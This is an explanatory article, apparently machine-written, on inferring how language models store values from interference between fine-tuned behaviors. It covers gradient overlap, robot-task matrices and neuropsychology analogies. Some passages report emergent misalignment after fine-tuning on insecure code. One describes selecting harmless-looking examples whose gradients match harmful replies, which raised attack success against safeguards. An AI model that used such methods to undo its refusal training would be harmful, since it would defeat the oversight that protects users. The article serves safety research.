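# Using interference between trained behaviors to find where language models store their values

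## What does it mean to ask where a model's values are stored?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Developers train such models to behave in particular ways, for instance to answer truthfully and to refuse dangerous requests. Training for one behavior often changes others. Interference here means a change in one behavior that comes from training or editing a model for another, whether the change helps or harms. All of a model's behaviors come from the same set of numbers, so the pattern of which behaviors change together and which do not change may be evidence about how its values are arranged internally.

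The best-known case comes from Betley and colleagues, who in 2025 trained several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, to write code with security holes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the trained models behaved in toxic ways on prompts unrelated to code.

How a model's values are arranged matters in practice. If they are linked, training one good behavior might encourage others, as happens with bad behavior. *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats this possibility as minor good news, mostly about relatively weak AI systems. If the values are separate, developers have to train and test each one. If good conduct depends on one small component, anyone who disables that component can bring out all the behavior it was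 suppressing.

### Weights, activations and directions

A running model consists of two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next. The model uses the weights to compute activations from a particular prompt. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of models, use "feature" to mean an internal representation of a concept, such as a bridge or a sarcastic tone. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) write that the weights encode a feature and the activations make it evident.

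Most current language models are transformers, built from a stack of layers. For each token the model keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, write a layer in two steps, which come to this if one leaves out a rescaling operation:

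h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as the layer receives it. The attention step consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and mainly move information between tokens. A head scores the tokens so far for relevance to the current one, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and uses them to weight the information it adds from those tokens to the current token's stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one token at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts. Since each step only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting values plus everything the layers have added so far, so a researcher can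 ask what a single head or MLP contributed.

A list of 4,000 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and moving the point in a given direction changes the numbers in fixed proportions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, many concepts correspond to such directions. How far the stream extends along a direction (its projection) then roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of the direction to the stream strengthens the concept. Beckmann and Queloz compare directions to sliders. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to find a direction for a character trait by averaging the activations for replies that show the trait, doing the same for replies that don't, and subtracting the second average from the first. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation, since some features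 seem to need a curved surface or several directions at once.

Models also appear to hold more features than their streams have dimensions, an idea known as superposition. They can do so if the features' directions overlap slightly, so activating one feature also activates its neighbors a little. The literature calls this overlap "interference" too, but it happens within a single run of a model whose weights do not change, whereas interference between trained behaviors is a lasting difference between a model before and after training. The overlap could be one cause of the lasting difference, in which case training that pushes along one direction would disturb its neighbors, even when the concepts are unrelated.

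### Fine-tuning and adapters

In pre-training, a model learns to predict a huge body of text. In post-training, developers then adjust the weights to make its replies in conversation more helpful, accurate and harmless. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. At each step, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the example replies more probable. Interference is possible because the examples specify only what the model should write in those cases, not which weights should change or how the model should respond to other prompts.

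Many experimenters leave the original weights alone and train an adapter, a small set of added weight changes. The usual kind goes back to *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation. Where a layer would multiply its input x by a weight matrix W, the adapted layer computes

y = Wx + BAx

and only the two thin matrices A and B change in training. As *BaLoRA* (2026) explains, B normally starts at zero, so the adapter does nothing until training begins, and afterwards one can merge it into the model by adding BA to W. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as an example of a layer's width and uses a rank of 8. A square matrix of that width has 16,777,216 weights; A and B together have 65,536, or one 256th as many. The rank also limits what the adapter can do. Whatever the input, BAx is a combination of at most eight directions, which makes the change easier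 to study than an unrestricted one.

### Values and dispositions

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. Philosophers call fragility a disposition, meaning a property that shows itself in a characteristic way under certain conditions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dispositions*, 2006). A fragile glass tends to break when struck, and a language model with a disposition tends to give a certain kind of reply to a certain kind of prompt. A model disposed to flatter, for example, will tend to praise a weak poem when its author asks for an opinion.

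A value is more general than a disposition, and is what a model consistently favors or avoids in its choices across many situations. Honesty would count as a value of a model that told the truth even when the user wanted praise, when a lie would have finished the task sooner, and when nobody was likely to check. A disposition need not reflect a value, since a habit of flattery could be a quirk of one type of conversation.

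Researchers differ over how much the word "value" should imply. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply. They judge this from the replies alone and make no claims about the model's inner nature. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, require a latent preference structure that stays stable across contexts. Stability is the important requirement for asking where values are stored, because a preference that appears in one conversation but not the next gives researchers little to locate.

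We can ask where a language model's values are stored even if we think it has only patterns of output and no values, because something in the model still makes its choices come out as they do. Philosophers disagree about what having values could involve beyond such patterns. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses dispositionalists, who hold that having beliefs and desires is a matter of having the right overall set of dispositions. Whatever produces a disposition is called its causal basis, as the molecular structure of a glass is the basis of its fragility. The same disposition can have different bases. Some objects are fragile because of an irregular atomic structure and others because of weak bonds between molecules. Likewise, two equally honest models could owe their honesty to quite different arrangements of weights.

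A model's values are observable only through its behavior, even when anyone can read its weights, because the weights aren't labeled with what they represent. To call something "the honesty direction", a researcher must first sort replies into honest and dishonest ones, and then check that moving along the direction changes how honest the replies are. Both steps rely on behavior. Asking the model about its values also relies on behavior, and the preferences it states can differ from its *revealed* preferences, the ones that show in its actual choices. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a recent turn in research toward revealed preferences for this reason.

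A model may also have a tendency that never shows in its behavior. A glass wrapped in packing material will survive a blow, but many philosophers would say that it is still fragile and that the packing only masks this disposition. A model that never lies in tests might have no tendency to lie, or it might have one that something blocks.

### The interference matrix

An interference matrix is a table with one row for each behavior that is trained or removed and one column for each behavior measured afterwards. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the score on behavior *j* after behavior *i* is trained or removed, minus the score before. If a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests before fine-tuning on bad medical advice and 60 after, the entry in the medical advice row and the refusal column is −35. The table need not be symmetric, because training on bad medical advice could change refusal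 even if training on refusal didn't change the model's medical advice.

Some columns should measure abilities, such as coding skill. We can't infer what a model favors from whether it can write a working program, but a drop in that column may mean that the training damaged the model in general.

### Four pictures of storage

In the row for bad medical advice, for example, a developer fine-tunes a model on confident, wrong answers to health questions. How this training should affect honesty, refusal and coding skill depends on how the model stores its values.

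| Storage | Honesty | Refusal of harmful requests | Coding skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared direction or character | Falls on all subjects | Falls | Survives, perhaps in the service of bad ends |
| Separate parts | Falls, possibly only in medicine | Holds | Holds |
| A thin gate | Mostly holds outside medicine | Falls, if the training opens the gate | Holds |
| Diffuse | Drifts | Drifts | Drifts |

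In the simplest version of shared storage, a single direction runs from good to bad conduct, and many behaviors depend on the model's position along it. In a richer version, those behaviors depend on a whole character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that pre-training produces a model able to simulate many characters, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the model behaves. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that reply to that prompt, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. Wrong medical answers are more likely to come from a malicious or sarcastic character than from a conscientious doctor. A malicious character would also lie about other subjects and have little reason to refuse harmful requests, but would code as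 well as before.

Wrong medical answers also fit a character who is incompetent rather than malicious, and a shift toward that character should make the code worse but leave refusals mostly unchanged. The character version therefore gives a definite prediction only once we know which character the examples suggest, which makes it harder to refute than the single-direction version.

A reader of *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked why a model would tie bad medical advice and bad political opinions together in one concept instead of giving them different circuits. The reader compared this to teaching a child to punch doctors and finding that the child also kicks cats and tramples flowers. Another reader replied that the child surely would. If the circuits are different, then honesty, refusal and the avoidance of harm each have their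 own direction or their own set of weights, and fine-tuning disturbs only the parts that the examples exercise. Training on confident falsehoods should then reduce honesty, either everywhere or, if the model has a separate part for honesty about medicine, only there. Refusal and coding should stay the same.

A thin gate is a small mechanism that controls whether a model uses an ability it has. Refusal is the natural candidate. A model may have learned from its pre-training text how to answer a dangerous question, while a later addition diverts the reply into an apology. The effect of training on the medical examples then depends on whether they pass through the gate. If the model would ordinarily have declined to give such advice, training has to open the gate, and refusal should collapse on other subjects as well. If the questions are harmless ones that the model would have answered anyway,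 the gate may not be involved at all. In either case, coding skill should stay intact, and honesty about geography or history should change little unless a gate was also holding back lies. A small amount of retraining should be enough to close the gate again.

The remaining possibility is that values are stored diffusely, with no separable part. No direction, subspace or set of weights would then change one value without changing much else. This differs from a representation merely being spread over many neurons. A direction in the residual stream may involve all 4,000 of its numbers and still be separable, because one can move along it without changing the perpendicular directions. If storage is diffuse, training on bad medical advice should shift honesty, refusal and coding skill together, with larger shifts for behaviors that resemble the training examples and for larger changes to the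 weights. Equally heavy training on harmless data should do comparable damage.

A real model could mix these arrangements, for example by using a gate for refusal and a shared character for honesty. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers refusal may not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one. This caution applies to all of the arrangements.

### Three senses of "where"

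"Where" can refer to the model's weights, in which case the question is which weights one must change to alter a value. Experimenters can investigate this by restricting which weights training can update. For example, *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares fine-tuning all layers with fine-tuning only three consecutive layers.

The question can also be about activations, meaning which direction, at which layer, carries the value while the model is producing a reply. Answering it for activations doesn't answer it for weights, or vice versa. A value can look compact in the activations but scattered in the weights, because dozens of heads and MLPs in different layers may all write to the same direction.

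The question may also be about the level of description. The same model can be described in terms of neurons, directions, circuits (groups of components that jointly carry out a computation) or a character with traits. Marks and colleagues' claim is about character, and it could be true even if the character's honesty and kindness depended on entirely different weights. The levels can also be connected. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), for example, turns a character into a vector by instructing a model to play the part and recording its activations. But failing to find a common set of weights behind two values doesn't show that the model lacks a common character, and two values that rise and fall together may not share any weights.

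## If training one behavior changes another, what follows about the inside of the model?

When training on behavior A changes behavior B, an interference matrix gives the size of the change. How much we can infer from it about the weights depends on how a training step affects a behavior, which we can work out with a little calculus.

### One training step

Training lowers a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the example replies a low probability. Write θ for the list of all the model's weights and L_A for the loss on examples of behavior A. The gradient ∇L_A is a list as long as θ, and each number in it is a slope: how fast the loss rises when one particular weight rises. Plain gradient descent moves every weight against its slope,

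θ′ = θ − η∇L_A

where the learning rate η sets the size of the step.

Now let s_B be a score for behavior B, such as the probability that the model refuses a harmful request, averaged over some test prompts. (A probability is more convenient than a count of refusals because it changes smoothly with the weights.) When the weights change slightly, s_B changes by about the slope of s_B for each weight times the change in that weight, added up over all the weights. Putting in the training step for the change gives

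s_B(θ′) − s_B(θ) ≈ −η ∇L_A · ∇s_B

The dot stands for the inner product, which is the sum of the two lists' entry-by-entry products. Lowering the loss on A lowers the score on B if the inner product is positive and raises it if the inner product is negative. The formula leaves out terms of order η², so halving the learning rate cuts the error to about a quarter. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, checked the approximation on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They compared predicted and actual changes in loss over single steps for 100 test images and found a correlation of 0.978.

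Written out in full, the inner product has one term for each weight:

∇L_A · ∇s_B = Σ_k (∂L_A/∂θ_k)(∂s_B/∂θ_k)

So a researcher can add up the terms for one attention head or layer and treat the sum as that component's share of the interference. The total interference may be small even when individual shares are large, because shares with opposite signs cancel. In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) similarly divided the loss change during training among individual weights, and found that barely more than half of the weights helped reduce the loss at any given step. Some entire layers moved, on balance, in a direction that raised it.

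Freezing a layer removes its terms from the sum, so the effect of freezing shows how much the layer contributed. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* compares training only a model's bottom three layers with training only its top three. It measures how well the model learns the trained behavior and how far that behavior spreads to other subjects, both on a probit scale, which stretches out percentages near 0 and 100. The slope of spread against learning is 0.63 for the bottom layers and 0.37 for the top ones, so the same amount of learning brings more spread when it happens early in the network.

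Both gradients depend on the model's current weights and on the prompts the experimenter chose. For example, a different set of harmful requests gives a different ∇s_B. Each entry in the matrix therefore describes one model, at one stage of training, on two particular sets of prompts.

### A model with three weights

Take a model with only three weights, u, a and b, all equal to 1, and two behaviors with scores

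s_A = u·a and s_B = u·b

We train the model to lower s_A, with a learning rate of 0.1. The slopes of s_A are 1 for u, 1 for a and 0 for b, so the step lowers u and a to 0.9 and leaves b at 1. Then s_A falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and s_B falls to 0.9 although the training didn't target B. The slopes of s_B are 1, 0 and 1, so the inner product is 1 and the predicted change is −0.1, which matches the actual change. For s_A, the formula predicts a fall of 0.2 instead of the actual 0.19 because it ignores the product of the changes in u and a.

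If b is −1 instead, s_B starts at −1 and the same step raises it to −0.9. The two behaviors still share the weight u, so two values that move in opposite directions can be just as linked as two that fall together. A large entry therefore suggests sharing, whatever its sign.

The interference also depends on the model's history. Let u be 0, a be 1 and b be 0, so that both scores are zero. A step of 0.1 that raises s_A takes both u and s_A to 0.1 and leaves s_B at zero. Now suppose earlier training had set b to 1. Both scores would still have started at zero, so no behavioral test would have shown a difference, but the same step would have raised both scores to 0.1.

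*Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports a very similar effect in real language models. It describes three pairs of behaviors and a preliminary training stage, called formation, meant to link the two behaviors in each pair. Formation alone left both behaviors at or near zero. Training on 1,000 examples of one behavior then increased both, while the same examples without formation increased only the behavior they showed. A matrix measured before formation would have had a zero where one measured afterwards had a large entry.

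A zero can also hide sharing that is already there. Give the model two weights, u and v, both equal to 1, and let

s_A = u + v and s_B = u − v

Both scores depend on both weights, with s_A = u + v and s_B = u − v. Their slopes are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the inner product is 1 − 1 = 0. A step of 0.1 takes both weights from 1 to 0.9 and s_A from 2 to 1.8, while s_B stays at 0 because the fall in u lowers it by 0.1 and the fall in v raises it by 0.1. Ablation would show that A and B share weights, because setting u to zero takes s_A from 2 to 1 and s_B from 0 to −1. Someone who had only the matrix might miss this and conclude that A and B are stored in separate parts.

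In one sense, though, the zero is correct. The score s_A changes only along the direction in which u and v rise together, and s_B changes only along the direction in which one rises as the other falls. These directions are perpendicular, so the two behaviors have separate directions in the same weights. That counts as being stored apart if "where" refers to directions among the weights, but not if it refers to individual weights.

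A behavior's score sometimes barely changes because it started near 0 or 100%. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives the first-order change in the probability that a model gives an acceptable reply. The formula contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability, given the reply so far, that the finished reply will be acceptable. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, about 25 times smaller. Other things being equal, a model that refuses almost every harmful request will at first barely change its refusals under training that would quickly shift a behavior that started nearer 50%. An unchanged score is therefore more informative if the behavior started well away from 0 and 100%.

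Inferring shared weights from interference is safer. If the inner product isn't zero, at least one weight must have a nonzero slope for both behaviors. But this conclusion is weak because nearly every weight in a transformer has some effect on nearly every reply. Interference is evidence of *gradient overlap*, meaning that the changes that help with A also, on balance, matter for B. A shared value would produce this overlap, but so would many other things.

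### Many steps, and a different optimizer

Fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and the total effect on B is roughly the sum of the effects of each one:

Δs_B ≈ −Σ_t η_t ∇L_A(θ_t) · ∇s_B(θ_t)

Each term uses the weights at step t, so the overlap at the start of training predicts the result only if the overlap stays about the same. In the three-weight model, the overlap shrinks. As a falls, the slope of s_A with respect to u falls too, and each further step changes s_B less. The terms that the formula ignores also accumulate. They are one reason why merging two weight changes into one model need not add their effects.

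The evidence on language models is fairly encouraging. The neural tangent kernel is a table of inner products between the gradients of a model's outputs on different inputs. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that fine-tuning changes the size of this kernel but leaves its directional structure very stable. Huang, Chen and Dong assume a similar stability in their derivation, and note that the support for it comes from fairly short runs that train all of a model's weights. Longer training, or training that starts from a less finished model, may well behave differently.

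The optimizer matters too. Most developers fine-tune language models with Adam, which keeps a running average of recent gradients and divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Weights with small slopes therefore move almost as far as weights with large ones. On the very first step, every weight with a nonzero slope moves by about the learning rate, and only the sign of the slope counts. Take

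s_A = u + 4v and s_B = 4u − v

The inner product of the slopes is 4 − 4 = 0. A plain step of 0.1 that lowers s_A reduces u by 0.1 and v by 0.4, and leaves s_B unchanged. Adam's first step reduces both weights by 0.1, which lowers s_B by 0.3. If we train on B instead, Adam reduces u by 0.1 and increases v by 0.1 to lower s_B, which raises s_A by 0.3. With the same model, weights and behaviors, plain gradient descent produces no interference, while Adam produces interference whose sign depends on which behavior we train.

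Plain gradient descent can't produce this last result in a single step if losses serve as the scores, because ∇L_A · ∇L_B is the same in either order. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves this symmetry for pairs of examples. Yet measured matrices are often asymmetric. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) trains adapters on one combination of task and language at a time, over 11 languages and four benchmarks, and tests each on all the others. Some tasks and languages gain from nearly any training, while others stay relatively isolated. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) also found frequent asymmetry among 67 behaviors in three open models, although they added directions to the activations rather than training the models. For trained behaviors, the choice of optimizer and the length of training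 could explain an asymmetric pair of entries, so an experimenter should rule these out before concluding that one value underlies another.

Despite these complications, gradient overlap can predict the results of whole training runs. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) replaced the plain gradient in the formula with Adam's step and used it to choose training data for models such as Llama 2 7B. They took a few sample questions from a test and selected the 5% of about 270,000 training examples whose steps best matched the samples' gradients. Training on this 5% often gave better test results than training on all the examples.

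### When the shared part is not a value

In the three-weight model, let u be the model's general willingness to answer questions, a the accuracy of its medical answers and b the fairness of its political answers, and let a refusal score zero on both subjects. Training that discourages medical answers lowers u, so the scores for accuracy and fairness fall together in the matrix. b is still 1, so the political answers the model does give are as fair as before, but the matrix looks as if a single value, such as integrity, lay behind both scores. The experimenter could detect this by scoring only the questions that the model answers, which means dividing s_B by u (0.90/0.9 = 1). A separate column for willingness to answer would also help.

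Willingness is only one candidate for u. If u were instead the length or format of replies, general competence, or obedience to instructions, the two scores would fall in the same way. A thin gate and a shared character would also both fit the product u·b.

Safety training seems to provide a case of this kind. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which He and colleagues looked for harmless training examples whose gradients aligned with those of harmful replies and not with those of refusals. Fine-tuning on 100 such examples raised the success rate of attacks on a model's safeguards to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. The selected examples were disproportionately lists, bullet points and math questions. A bulleted list and a harmful reply have no obvious value in common. He and colleagues compared gradients over only the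 first ten tokens of each reply, so the two may instead share the way a compliant answer begins.

Reddy and colleagues designed their own test to exclude explanations based on format. They took the 6,000 examples of insecure code that Betley and colleagues had used, along with 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code, and measured how well the gradient of each example aligned with the gradients of harmful replies to questions that weren't about code. In a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, a randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time. In the Qwen coding model, the figure was 60.4%, compared with 50% by chance. Since both sets contain similar code, the difference must come from something about the insecurity, but we can't determine from these percentages whether it is malice, carelessness or a narrower trait. Both models had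 also already been trained on the insecure code, whereas *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes a comparable measurement at the first step of training.

Reddy and colleagues also used this method to filter training data. They removed the 20% of examples in Tulu 3, a large post-training dataset, whose gradients aligned best with unsafe replies. Qwen, Llama and Olmo models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated attack and mostly kept their abilities, so the overlap did affect the models' behavior. But the removed examples included arithmetic word problems and failed attempts to use software tools, so a shared value is again an unlikely explanation for much of the overlap.

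### Conflict and affinity between tasks

Researchers in multi-task learning, who train one network on several tasks at once, have measured interference for years, mostly in order to avoid it. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, say that two gradients g_A and g_B conflict when their cosine is negative:

cos φ = (g_A · g_B) / (|g_A| |g_B|)

The cosine is the inner product divided by the product of the gradients' lengths, and runs from −1 to 1. When two gradients conflict, the method in that paper removes the part of each that points against the other. Yu and colleagues don't think conflict is harmful by itself, since a small step along the average of two conflicting gradients still reduces the combined loss. They expect damage when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss is sharply curved, because a step then helps the dominant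 task less, and hurts the other task more, than you would predict from the slopes alone.

Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, measured the effect of an actual step. Their affinity of task A for task B is

Z(A→B) = 1 − L_B(after a step on A) / L_B(before)

If a step on A takes the loss on B from 2.0 to 1.9, the affinity is 0.05. Single steps vary a lot, so the method averages the affinity over training and groups tasks by that average. On nine facial attributes in photographs, these groups did better than groups based on the cosine, though for one attribute the method chose the worst partner available.

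Fifty and colleagues then trained networks on all 511 combinations of the nine attributes to find which groupings were actually best. When they repeated this with a doubled learning rate and with smaller batches of examples, the best groupings changed. Those from the doubled learning rate were 1.2% to 3.2% less accurate than the best ones under the original settings. The relationships between the attributes hadn't changed, so the groupings partly reflected the training procedure. They also warn readers not to mistake affinity for similarity between tasks.

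Later papers dispute how well gradient conflict predicts the results of joint training. *ForkMerge* (2023) finds no strong correlation between conflicting gradients and harm from training on an extra task, and the harm is sometimes worse when the gradients agree closely. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) also finds that the amount of conflict is a poor guide to performance. These results are compatible with the first-order formula, which describes the effect of a small step, not a network's performance after long joint training. But they are evidence against treating conflict alone as a sign that two tasks need different machinery.

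Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, offer an explanation for the mixed record. They trained networks to predict properties of molecules and tested whether the cosine between two tasks' gradients matched the correlation between the properties. For 27 drug side effects, all measured on the same compounds, the two matched closely (a correlation of 0.94). They then split the compounds so that the tasks shared fewer of them, and below about 30% overlap the match was no better than noise. They argue that when two tasks use different inputs, the cosine reflects differences between the inputs.

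Zhang and Cheng go further and claim that gradients from entirely separate inputs carry no information about how tasks are related. This seems too strong for language models, given that Xia and colleagues used gradients to choose training data that helped on tests with quite different questions. Still, the concern applies to values, because prompts that test honesty and prompts that test refusal usually have nothing in common, and a difference in their topics or wording could look like a difference between the values. A fairer comparison would score the same replies for both values, or use matched pairs as Reddy and colleagues did.

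### A full matrix for 65 robot tasks

In *MorphAct*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured a complete interference matrix for π0.5, a robot-control model. The model has a vision-language part with 2.9 billion weights, which interprets camera images and instructions, and an action part with 0.4 billion, which produces movements. They used 65 tasks from a simulated kitchen, such as opening a microwave and turning off a stove. For each task, they took one gradient step on 16 samples, measured the loss on 16 other samples from every task, and restored the original weights before the next step. They did this four times with different samples.

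All 260 steps reduced the loss on the samples that produced them, by 2.38% on average. Each step raised the loss on at least 22 of the other 64 tasks, and the median step did so on 32. The experimenters also tested each step on fresh samples of the same task, taken from separate recordings. Those results provide a baseline for judging whether the increases reflect widespread conflict between tasks.

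| | Same task, fresh samples | Different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Steps after which the loss rose | 133 of 260 (51%) | 8,310 of 16,640 (50%) |
| Average size of the rise | 0.097% | 0.044% |
| Negative cosine, vision-language part | 38.9% | 47.8% |
| Negative cosine, action part | 42.7% | 48.3% |

A step on one task raised the loss on samples of a different task about half the time, as chance would predict, and raised the loss on new samples of the same task about as often. This result alone is not evidence that opening a microwave conflicts with turning off a stove. The cosines, which Liu and colleagues calculated from larger batches and over 16 rounds, do show a difference. Nearly half of the comparisons between tasks were negative, compared with about 40% of those within a task. The conflict due to the tasks themselves is therefore at most the gap of six to nine percentage points.

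A matrix for values needs the same baseline. Its diagonal should show how training on honesty affects honesty on *new* prompts. If that effect is weak or erratic, we can't use the training's lack of effect on refusal to judge whether honesty and refusal are stored separately.

Liu and colleagues also divided each cosine among 66 groups of weights, most of them single transformer layers, and calculated how much of the groups' contributions canceled out. If one group contributes 0.3 and another −0.2, their sizes add up to 0.5 but the total is 0.1, so 80% has canceled. In the example with u + v and u − v, everything cancels. In the vision-language part of π0.5, 36% of the contributions canceled between tasks and 24% within them. In the action part, 31% and 23% did. So a near-zero entry in a real network can be the sum of larger components with opposite signs.

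In the action part, the 5.3 million weights outside the transformer layers make up about 1% of the total but accounted for 39% of the negative contributions between tasks. An experimenter could freeze or ablate this small set of weights next, though the 39% figure doesn't show that they are a special site of conflict, because a group with large gradients would contribute heavily to agreement as well.

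## What did the study of brain damage learn about this kind of inference?

Neuropsychologists faced a similar problem long before language models existed. They couldn't take a mind apart, so they inferred its parts from the abilities people lost after strokes and other injuries. They call such damage a lesion, and its counterpart in a network is ablation.

### Association and dissociation

Two deficits are associated when patients tend to have both. A patient who does much better on one task than on another shows a single dissociation, and two patients with opposite single dissociations make a double dissociation. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005) gives an example from reading. One patient, KT, could read all regular words and made-up words but only 47% of irregular words. Another, WB, could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Some psychologists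 concluded that readers have one module for spelling rules and another for whole words.

When a patient loses abilities A and B together, that is only weak evidence that the two depend on a shared part of the brain, because a lesion can damage two separate parts that happen to be adjacent. Even a hundred such patients can't rule out that one ability can be lost without the other, and a single patient who has lost A but kept B is enough to show that it can.

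A single dissociation has a different weakness in that the spared task may be easier. Someone who can still add but can't do long division may not have lost a part of the brain specialized for division. Difficulty doesn't as easily explain a double dissociation, where two patients show opposite patterns, because the same task would have to be easier for one patient and harder for the other. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call double dissociation the gold standard for establishing modularity.

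A single resource can produce some double dissociations. Suppose a mildly injured patient scores 90% on task 1 and 70% on task 2, while a severely injured patient scores 20% and 50%. Each patient does better on a different task, but both tasks could draw on one resource if performance on task 1 withstands mild damage and then collapses, while performance on task 2 declines steadily. A single resource can't produce a crossover, in which each patient beats the other on one task, as long as having more of the resource never lowers a score. The patient with more of it would then do at least as well on both tasks, as the mildly injured patient does here.

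### Plaut's network

In 1995 Plaut published a network that showed a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words, although neither kind of word had its own module. Real patients show the same pattern. Bullinaria cites a crossover between two patients, in which CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones.

The network learned to read 40 words. Letters activated a layer of 10 hidden units, which activated some of 98 meaning units, each standing for one feature of meaning. Another 10 "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units until the pattern settled on the meaning of a known word. A similar arrangement then produced the pronunciation. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words.

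Plaut's network mostly lost abstract words when he removed connections between the letters and the hidden layer, and mostly lost concrete words when he removed connections to the clean-up units. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, explain that concrete words have richer meanings, so they made better use of the clean-up loop and depended less on the direct path. All the words used both the loop and the direct path, so the lesions had separated two stages of processing that the two kinds of word relied on to different degrees.

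McClelland and Lupyan also built their own example, a single network that learned the past tenses of regular and irregular verbs. Without any impairment, it got every verb right. With 80% of its connections missing from the start of training, it got 75% of regular verbs and 22% of irregular ones right. In another version, they kept all the connections but hid the regular ending in 60% of the training examples, to imitate a child who can't hear it well. That network got 38% of regular verbs and 97% of irregular ones right.

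The second impairment changed only the examples, as fine-tuning does. Similarly, two rows of an interference matrix could form a double dissociation because their training sets taught different things, even if one mechanism handled both behaviors.

### Do double dissociations survive in larger networks?

Also in 1995, Bullinaria and Chater reached what looked like the opposite conclusion. They trained networks on many items that followed a rule and a few exceptions, then damaged the networks by removing units or connections, shrinking the weights, or adding noise to them. In small networks, the damage could impair either kind of item more than the other, which produced convincing double dissociations. In larger networks, these faded until only a single dissociation was left, with the exceptions failing first.

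The exceptions fail first because of interference during training. In a reading network that Bullinaria describes, further training on "dint" reduces the error on "tint", while training on "pint" increases it. Training on one word that follows the rule also improves the others that follow it, so the network learns these words sooner and more firmly, and loses them only after more damage.

Small networks behave erratically because single units matter too much. Each output unit adds up positive and negative contributions from the hidden units. With 30 hidden units, many single contributions were larger than the total, so removing one hidden unit could reverse the answer, which made that unit in effect a module. Very few contributions were that large in networks with 100 hidden units. Bullinaria estimates that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units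 to avoid the problem.

Bullinaria accepts that Plaut's network shows a double dissociation, doesn't attribute it to the network's small size, and disputes only whether the two damaged sites should be called modules. Plaut has the stronger argument, because psychologists had inferred a module for each *kind of word*, and the network had no such modules. Bullinaria and Chater are right that small networks mislead, but their broader claim that a fully distributed network can produce only single dissociations was too strong. Bullinaria later obtained a crossover from a network with 100 hidden units by presenting the exceptions about 30 times as often as the regular items and comparing the removal of units with the removal of connections. This took careful balancing, though some of that balance may exist in real languages, since irregular words tend to die out or become regular unless they are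 common.

Language models are much larger than any of these networks, but they also have far more to store. If they hold more features than their streams have dimensions, a single component could still matter too much despite the model's size.

### What can a dissociation rule out?

In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), Chater argues that even an extreme double dissociation can occur between two tasks that share almost all their machinery. If each task depends on one tiny component that the other doesn't use, damage to either component would spoil one task and spare the other. Similarly, one person may be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, even though people digest both foods with the same system.

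A double dissociation may not even require special components for the two tasks, because it can come entirely from backup strategies. Chater imagines someone who writes on a blackboard and picks fruit, normally standing up and using the right hand for both. If the right hand is injured, the person can't write properly but can still pick fruit with the left. If the legs are injured, the person can't pick fruit but can still write from a chair.

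Chater is right that a double dissociation doesn't establish separate systems. But we are asking which changes alter one value and spare another, and a change to a tiny specialized component, such as a thin gate, would count. The double dissociation researchers have reported between refusing and producing harmful answers might come from small components like this, attached to a large shared system.

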